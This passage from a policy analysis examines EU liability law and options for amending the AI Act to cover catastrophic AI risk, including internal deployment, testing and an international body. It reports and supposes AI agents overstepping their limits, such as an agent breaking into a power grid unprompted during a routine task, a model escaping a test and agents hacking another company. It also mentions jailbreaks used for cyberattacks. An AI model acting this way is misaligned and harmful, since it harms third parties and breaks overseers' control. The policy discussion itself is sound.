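If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

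The presumption about safety requirements could connect the directive to the AI Act. If the Commission found that a provider had breached Article 55 by doing too little about cyber offence, victims of a cyberattack could argue that the model broke a mandatory safety requirement. The provider would reply that Article 55 tells companies how to manage risks and sets no safety standard for the model itself. No court has decided the question. If victims won the argument, the AI Office's investigations would be much more useful to them.

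A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. It is not enough for an AI developer to say, as developers often do, that it cannot predict what its models will do, because the test is what anyone could have known. A company therefore gains nothing by not looking. A provider that runs a model on its own computers and keeps updating it also remains in control, so discoveries made after the release count. And the European Union states in recital 32 that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Since July 2026, any developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known that agents sometimes attack outside systems.

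The defence also varies by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### A regional power cut

Suppose a cyberattack in January 2028 cuts off electricity to two million homes for four days. Twelve people die, pipes freeze and burst in several thousand houses, and many computers fail. The attack involved an AI model that its provider released in the EU in 2027. In one version, criminals used the model to find a flaw in the grid operator's control software. In the other, a software company gave a routine task to an agent running on the model, and the agent broke into the grid's systems without anyone asking it to.

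| Loss | Claim under the Product Liability Directive | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Yes, including medical and funeral costs; relatives' own losses depend on national law | Negligence under national law |
| Damaged homes | Yes, including spoiled food; a home insurer that has paid can claim instead | Negligence under national law |
| Lost data | Yes for private files that the owner can't restore for free; no for work files | Data protection law, if personal data leaked |
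| Firms' lost income | No | National law, which differs widely |

The losses in the last row could easily be the largest. A blackout unrelated to AI left Spain and Portugal without power for most of a day in April 2025, and the Spanish employers' federation CEOE estimated the cost at €1.6 billion. In Germany, if someone negligently cuts a factory's power cable and production merely stops, the factory generally cannot recover its lost income. A poultry farmer did win compensation in 1964 when his eggs spoiled in an unpowered incubator, because the eggs were his property. French law does not generally bar claims for lost income alone, but a firm there would still have to prove fault and causation.

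If the agent acted unprompted, the households have a fairly good case. An agent that attacks a power grid during a routine task is a very clear example of an obvious malfunction, so a court should presume a defect. The company that built the agent and the provider of the model inside it could each be liable for the full amount. The provider might use the defence available to component makers, arguing that the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions the agent's maker gave the provider. If the provider is based outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

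The case fails if the agent was running on an unreleased model in a test, as in the Hugging Face incident. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A model that a company uses commercially in its Dublin office could count as in service, but a model that it only tests in California could not. Victims would then have to prove negligence under national law, probably against a foreign company. Hugging Face itself could not have used the new directive even if it had been in force, both because it is a company and because the model that did most of the hacking was never on sale.

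If criminals used the model, proving a defect is much harder. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because someone else contributed to the damage, but the claimant must first show that the product was defective. Misuse alone does not prove this, just as a stabbing does not prove that a kitchen knife is defective. The provider could point to recital 46, where legislators describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The households could reply that the public is entitled to expect a powerful model to refuse requests to attack a grid, especially when Article 55 requires its provider to reduce that risk. Their case would be stronger if the criminals had used a well-known jailbreak that the provider had failed to fix.

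Even then, the households may not know which model the attackers used. A court can order a company to disclose its records only after the victims have identified whom to sue, and the grid operator does not have to mention AI in its incident report. If the attackers used three models, or could have found the flaw with an older one, each provider can argue that its own product made no difference.

The maker of the control software may be easier to hold liable. The directive treats a security flaw as a possible defect, and the manufacturer can still be liable if criminals exploited it. But grid software often stays in use for decades, so this software may well have reached the market before December 2026, too early for the directive to cover it. Electricity also counts as a product, so the grid operator might be liable for a surge that burned out people's appliances, but probably not for a power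 cut, because it supplied no product then.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission had planned a second law for cases like these. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to win. It aimed to help claimants prove causation and would have covered damage to companies as well as individuals, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. To help claimants, it would have used duties to disclose evidence and "rebuttable presumptions of fault", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*.

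This would have helped the firms in the example less than it seems. National law would still have determined which losses could be compensated, so a German factory would have received nothing for lost production. The disclosure duties applied to high-risk AI systems, because the Commission wrote the proposal before the AI Act had rules on general-purpose models.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal as part of its drive to simplify EU law. According to Soares, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" from national governments. The directive's supporters in the Parliament blamed the withdrawal on pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

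The Parliament was itself divided. Its Internal Market Committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee argued that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios and that outside investors would fund lawsuits that burdened small firms, according to BABL AI's summary, *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. In December, the Legal Affairs Committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

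The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the argument. In the Parliament's debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba asked the Commission to bring back the directive. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called for a new liability act that would also cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. The new directive already puts software under the same rules as phone chargers, which weakens her comparison. But the directive doesn't cover a charger that explodes in the manufacturer's laboratory and burns down the house next door. Her proposal would cover such cases, which resemble the Hugging Face incident.

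Axel Voss, a German conservative who has long campaigned for AI liability rules, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Voss's political group, objected that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it do not yet apply. This is a fair argument against new safety duties, but it doesn't answer Benifei's point, because the AI Act will not compensate anyone even when all of it applies.

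### When the damage is too large for a lawsuit

A company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth €100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing €1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only €1 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. If the disaster happened, victims would receive at most ten cents for every euro they lost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and a ban on liability caps does not solve it. The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up funds for victims of bankrupt manufacturers, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

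Large losses can go unclaimed when they are spread across many people. If two million households each lost €80 of food in the power cut, the total would be €160 million, but hardly anyone would go to court over €80. Directive (EU) 2020/1828 allows consumer organisations to sue for many people at once. Much of the money for these cases comes from the outside investors whom the Internal Market Committee worried about.

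Some harm can't be traced to anyone. An attacker who designs a pathogen with a downloaded model leaves no record with the model's developer. The Product Liability Directive also exempts developers that release a model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. It doesn't cover slow damage to a society's ability to govern itself, which has no single cause. Claims under the directive expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

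### Would nuclear law be a better model?

The Product Liability Directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, whose rules are stricter. Under the Paris Convention, which many EU countries have joined, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for damage even if nothing was defective. Victims can claim only from the operator, so they don't have to work out which supplier was to blame. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, normally for at least €700 million, and a companion treaty adds public money to bring the total to €1.5 billion.

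If such a regime applied to AI, claimants would no longer have to prove that a model was defective, which is the weakest part of many claims because nobody has agreed how safe a model should be. Compulsory insurance would also lead insurers to scrutinise AI companies, alongside the AI Office. An insurer that stood to lose €700 million would want to know how a company contains its agents, and it could raise the premium or refuse cover without waiting for the AI Office to investigate.

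In 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, in a resolution that Voss drafted (described in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). The resolution would have made insurance compulsory, but it capped total compensation for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system at €2 million, far too little for a disaster. A study that the Parliament published in July 2025 again recommended strict liability. It criticised the Commission for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive but argued that the original proposal was worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

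That study's proposed regime would cover "physical or virtual harm" from systems that the AI Act defines as high-risk (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). It could therefore apply to an AI system that balances the load on a power grid, but not to a general-purpose model that a criminal uses to attack the grid. To cover catastrophic risk, legislators would have to extend the regime to models with systemic risk.

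Insurers would find it hard to price cover for those models because there are no past catastrophes to learn from. A flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from every customer in the same week, whereas claims for car crashes are spread over time. Insurers already avoid comparable risks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

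Opponents also fear that strict liability would favour the largest companies, since Google could afford a premium that would ruin a start-up. Limiting the duty to models with systemic risk would spare most small firms. But the duty would probably still stop companies from releasing the strongest open-weight models, because no insurer could monitor what people do with the copies. That is a drawback or an advantage, depending on how dangerous one thinks such releases are.

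Strict liability for misuse also raises a fairness problem, because providers do not control the criminals who use their models the way nuclear operators control their reactors. If providers had to pay for every crime that their models made easier, they might refuse to help security researchers, who look for the same flaws as attackers. This objection is much weaker when an agent acts unprompted, because there is no criminal to blame, the victim could have done little, and the developer chose how to train the model and what it could access. Strict liability would therefore be easier to justify for unprompted actions, including those during tests, than for misuse.

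Even nuclear insurance covers only a small part of the damage from the worst accidents. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan required the plant's operator to carry 120 billion yen of insurance. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the operator could pay only because the state lent it the money. A compulsory insurance scheme for AI would have to settle in advance who pays for damage above the insured amount. Only governments could pay that excess after an epidemic or a long failure of the power grid.

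## How could the gaps be filled, and who objects?

Compensation comes after the damage. To prevent more of it, the EU could change the rules on general-purpose models in six ways, which differ in who can block them and how far they can go:

| Route | Who acts | What it can change | What it cannot change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised guidelines | The Commission | How it interprets the Act's terms | The Act itself, or how courts read it | About three months in 2025, from consultation to publication |
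| Updated Code | Experts draft, the AI Office organises, companies choose whether to sign | Tests, risk tiers and reporting deadlines for signatories | The duties of other companies | About nine months for the first version |
| Delegated acts | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, benchmarks and Annex XIII | The duties in Article 55, or the limit to general-purpose models | Three to six months after adoption, plus drafting |
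| Binding common rules | The Commission, with a committee of national officials | How all providers carry out Articles 53 and 55 | Who has those duties | No fixed time; the AI Office must first find the Code inadequate |
| Article 112 review | The Commission | Nothing directly, but it can lead to a proposal | The law itself | Reports due by August 2028, 2029 and 2031 |
| New law | The Commission proposes, Parliament and the Council decide | Almost anything in the Act | The member states' responsibility for national security | Eight months for the 2026 amendment, over three years for the original Act |

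Guidelines can do a lot because Chapter V leaves so much open, but they are not binding. Delegated acts, which let the European Commission amend specified details of a law, bind everyone. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to use them to update the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and also lets it add benchmarks. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six, according to the Commission's *Article 97* page.

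Common rules under Article 56 are unlikely for now. The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed in 2025 that the Code was adequate, and most leading developers have signed it. To impose common rules, the Commission would have to reverse its judgement.

The review clause is slow. As adopted in 2024, it requires yearly checks of the banned practices and the high-risk list, but not of Chapter V. The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives August 2028 as the deadline for assessing whether the AI Office has enough powers, and August 2029 for reviewing the whole Act. The Commission may propose amendments earlier if technological developments require them.

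The EU can pass a new law in less than a year. The European Commission proposed the latest amendment to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, and it took effect on 27 July. But that amendment postponed duties due to start on 2 August, so lawmakers had a deadline. A law that added duties would have no such deadline and would face more opposition.

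### The lightest route for each gap

Collecting reports of near misses may not require a new rule at first. The Commission could regularly ask every provider of a model with systemic risk about failed attacks and escapes, much as it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November. An updated Code could then require signatories to report near misses without being asked. Guidelines would be a weaker basis, because Article 3(49) covers only events that lead to harm. Requiring reports from every company would take an amendment.

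To address the problem that companies set their own risk criteria, the Commission could begin by publishing an interpretation of the Code, as it did in October 2026 for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. That report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist, but leaves the Code unchanged. A similar report on Commitment 4 could recommend common risk tiers. If it recommended setting a tier at a 25 percent success rate in simulated attacks, a company that chose 50 percent would at least have to explain why.

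Putting the recommended tiers into the Code would make them firmer, but companies could refuse to sign the new version. Common rules would not need companies' signatures, though a company could argue in court that a maximum level of risk is a new duty rather than a way of implementing Article 55. A harmonised standard is further off, since the European Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

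A new law could set a minimum level of safety. A recent precedent is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which bans AI systems designed to make certain sexual images. It also bans any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Legislators could apply the same test to systems that give step-by-step help with making a pathogen. People would argue about what is "adequate", but providers could no longer choose their own standard.

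The European Commission can revise Annex XIII by delegated act, but this would not cover specialised biology models such as ESM3, because the annex applies only to general-purpose models. Courts might reject broader guidelines, so the safest route is to amend Article 51, perhaps with a separate compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training the largest version of ESM3 took about ten times that.

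The Commission could use its guidelines to restate its position on internal deployment. Recital 97 exempts models used for harmless internal processes, but the Commission stated in a 2024 Q&A that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the same recital, such models should always carry the relevant duties. This answers one objection to Pistillo's argument for coverage, because the exception would no longer exempt most of the models that matter. His argument still depends on using a recital to extend an article, and only an amendment can fix that.

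Limiting harms that have no single source would take a new law, and probably several, since the harms range from market crashes to the loss of skills in public administration. The law would have to make someone responsible for the total effect, as governments are for air quality. Without a new law, the Code could still require signatories to share data on how heavily customers depend on their models, and the AI Office could add up the results.

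### Adding four words to Article 2

The obvious way to cover internal deployment is to add "or putting into service" for general-purpose models in Article 2(1)(a). The clause already uses those words for AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's edition shows, so the Act covers systems that a company builds for its own use.

On their own, those words would achieve little, because three definitions in Article 3 would get in the way:

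- Article 3(3) makes a company a provider if it puts an AI system into service, but not a model.
- Article 3(11) defines putting into service only for systems, and only for their "intended purpose", which a general-purpose model lacks.
- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. A model that designs its successors and never goes on sale could stay excluded forever.

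Legislators would have to change all three. The exemptions for scientific research and for testing could stay as they are, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) already mention models that a company has put into service. The drafters evidently thought a company could put a model into service, but they left this out of the clause that defines the Act's scope.

With these changes, the Act would clearly cover the US company whose Dublin engineers use a coding agent that it does not sell. It would also cover a developer that finds its model too dangerous to release but lets its researchers in Paris keep using it. A bank that trained a very large model for its own staff would have the same duties as a company that sells one.

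The amendment would also cover many models that pose no large-scale risk. The Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $110,000 at the rental price assumed earlier, $2 per chip-hour. A university that trained a writing assistant for its students and administrators would have to meet all the duties in Article 53. The research exemption would not apply, because writing letters is not research, and the open-source exemption would apply only if the university published the model. A small software firm with an in-house model would have the same duties, though most small firms adapt someone else's model and use too little compute to count as its provider.

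Limiting the new wording to models with systemic risk would solve most of this. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP costs about a hundred times as much, so few universities would be covered, and any that were would have a model worth examining. Article 55 would then apply to internal use of these models, while other developers would still take on the lighter duties in Article 53 only when they sell a model.

Even the improved version would miss some of the most important cases. "Own use in the Union" would not cover a model that runs only in American data centres for American staff, even if it designed products sold in Europe. The phrase would probably not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face incident either, because of the exemption for testing. Specialised and military models would also remain uncovered.

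Legislators could deal with the American model by attaching the duty to the company. Any provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market would have to assess its other advanced models, wherever it used them. This is closer to California's approach and would be much harder to avoid, since a company could escape the duty only by leaving the European market. It would also provoke a bigger dispute with Washington over whether the EU may regulate research in the United States.

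For dangerous tests, a narrower change would be enough. Article 2(8) already denies the exemption to tests in real-world conditions. Legislators could also deny it to tests in which an advanced model could reach outside networks, and require containment for those tests. The rule would apply before an escape, so the Commission would not have to argue afterwards that the test no longer counted as one. However, the rule would work for a laboratory in California only if legislators also made the change that attaches duties to the company.

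### Should anyone have to approve a model first?

Soares reports that Axel Voss proposed an international inspection regime in October that would include mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. If a regulator also had to approve the results, the burden of proof would shift from the Commission to the company.

Prior approval would help most with models that anyone can download, because a recall cannot retrieve copies that have already been downloaded. It would add less for models that run on the provider's own computers, because the Commission can restrict access to them later. Approval would add nothing for models that stay inside the company unless it also covered internal use.

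The main difficulty is that there is no agreed standard a model must meet to pass. A medicines regulator can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, but the AI Office would have to judge how likely a model is to help with an attack that has never happened. If it approved a model that later caused a disaster, the developer would cite the approval in its defence. If it refused too often, companies might release their models elsewhere first. Delay can make Europe less safe, because models can also help with defence. European institutions waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find flaws in their own software.

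A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. Under EU merger control, companies must already notify a large merger and normally cannot complete it during a first review of 25 working days. A similar rule for advanced models would put the review before release, whereas the AI Office may now receive a signatory's full report up to 15 business days afterwards. If five people reviewed each model for five weeks, a team of 40 could review about 70 models a year, provided it did nothing else. Reviewers could catch missing tests and weak reasoning, but probably not a danger that the company itself had overlooked.

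Signatories could accept a waiting period in an updated Code. Making it binding on everyone would require an amendment.

### Enforce first or legislate?

In Parliament's October debate, Greens and Socialists argued against leaving the rules to AI companies. The German Green Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to warnings published by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Voss sits with the centre-right, so the dispute does not strictly follow party lines.

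Amodei has asked for third-party evaluators and for a waiver from antitrust law so that AI companies can coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this became law in Europe in August 2025. This is only partly true for evaluators, because the requirement to use them comes from the voluntary Code. The AI Act contains no waiver from competition law.

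The Commission's main answer so far is to enforce its existing rules, which Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep doing. According to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk, the Commission had not decided by late September whether to regulate more, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

Enforcing the Act before amending it makes sense up to a point. The Commission has barely used its new powers, so nobody knows how much Article 55 can achieve. A court might also confirm that the Act covers internal deployment, which would make part of the amendment unnecessary. But a judgment could take years, and the Commission cannot enforce the Act against models it does not cover. The civil-society groups behind November's open letter are closer to the Commission than to Voss on this. According to Uuk's summary, they want stronger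 enforcement and an international body, but do not ask for a new EU law.

Opponents of more regulation worry mainly about competitiveness. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who helped steer the 2026 amendment through Parliament, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind. In her view, Europe can shape global rules only if it leads in developing AI. Some governments share this concern, including France and Germany, which pushed for the higher compute threshold.

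The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and that the 2026 amendment only bought time. Her complaint concerns high-risk systems such as recruitment software, which thousands of European firms make or use. It is much weaker against Article 55, whose duties fall on a few developers, mostly American or Chinese, with the French company Mistral as the main exception. A higher compute threshold with stricter duties above it would answer much of the competitiveness objection, as long as the Commission could still designate dangerous models below the threshold.

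Some critics also object that catastrophic risk is too speculative to legislate on. President Trump has called existential risk from AI (a threat to humanity's survival) a "hoax". A more careful version of the objection has some force, because no AI model has caused a catastrophe, a laboratory trial found that AI did not significantly help novices in biology, and companies cannot reliably measure loss of control. Rules based on imagined disasters could burden useful products and miss the harms that do occur.

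This objection is strongest against new rules on AI-enabled coups or the gradual loss of human influence. It is weak against rules on cyberattacks, since models have already found serious flaws in real software and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. It is also a better argument against bans than against duties to test and report. A reporting duty takes some staff time, but it produces evidence that would support abolishing the duty if the danger turns out to be small. Without such a duty, a real danger might not be proven until it causes a disaster.

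Risto Uuk, who helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose models at the Future of Life Institute, thinks the law can cope with unexpected developments. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), he disputes that ChatGPT caught legislators unprepared. His institute and others warned about general-purpose AI in a consultation in August 2021, and the Slovenian presidency of the Council raised the issue that November, a year before ChatGPT. Legislators then left the details to a Code that nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft, so the EU could update its expectations without reopening the law.

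Uuk is right about the details, but the Code and guidelines can change how a provider must assess a model, not which models the Act covers. Most of the history he describes also took place before the Act became law, when changing it meant editing a draft. The compute threshold is a better test of whether the Act can keep up with the market, because the Commission can update it without a new law. Bertuzzi called it an early test of this, and it is still the figure legislators chose in 2023. Uuk writes that the real test began with enforcement in August.

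### An international body

Amending EU law would not give European officials access to an American laboratory that sells nothing in Europe. Partly for this reason, the EU has backed a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the initiative, and 20 other countries have signed it, according to Uuk. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, which the open letter asks EU leaders to support.

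The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That board coordinates national regulators and recommends standards, but cannot force anyone to adopt them. A similar body for AI could still collect incident reports and warn other governments within days. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government about the Medicare breach. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the EU wants to work with other countries on evaluating models and verifying companies' claims, which would spare each country from building the same expertise.

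Some members of the European Parliament want binding powers. Voss's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In October, Parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee backed an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. The treaty would build on the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on voluntary principles for AI developers in 2023 (Soares).

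Uranium is easier to inspect than an AI model because it is hard to produce and can be weighed, whereas anyone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor large data centres more easily than the models themselves. They would miss small models trained to imitate larger ones, and they would need permission to enter the data centres.

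The most capable models come from the United States and China, so an international body without those two countries could inspect few of them. The US government opposes international rules, arguing that they hold back innovation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the new Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject, but that this would take time.
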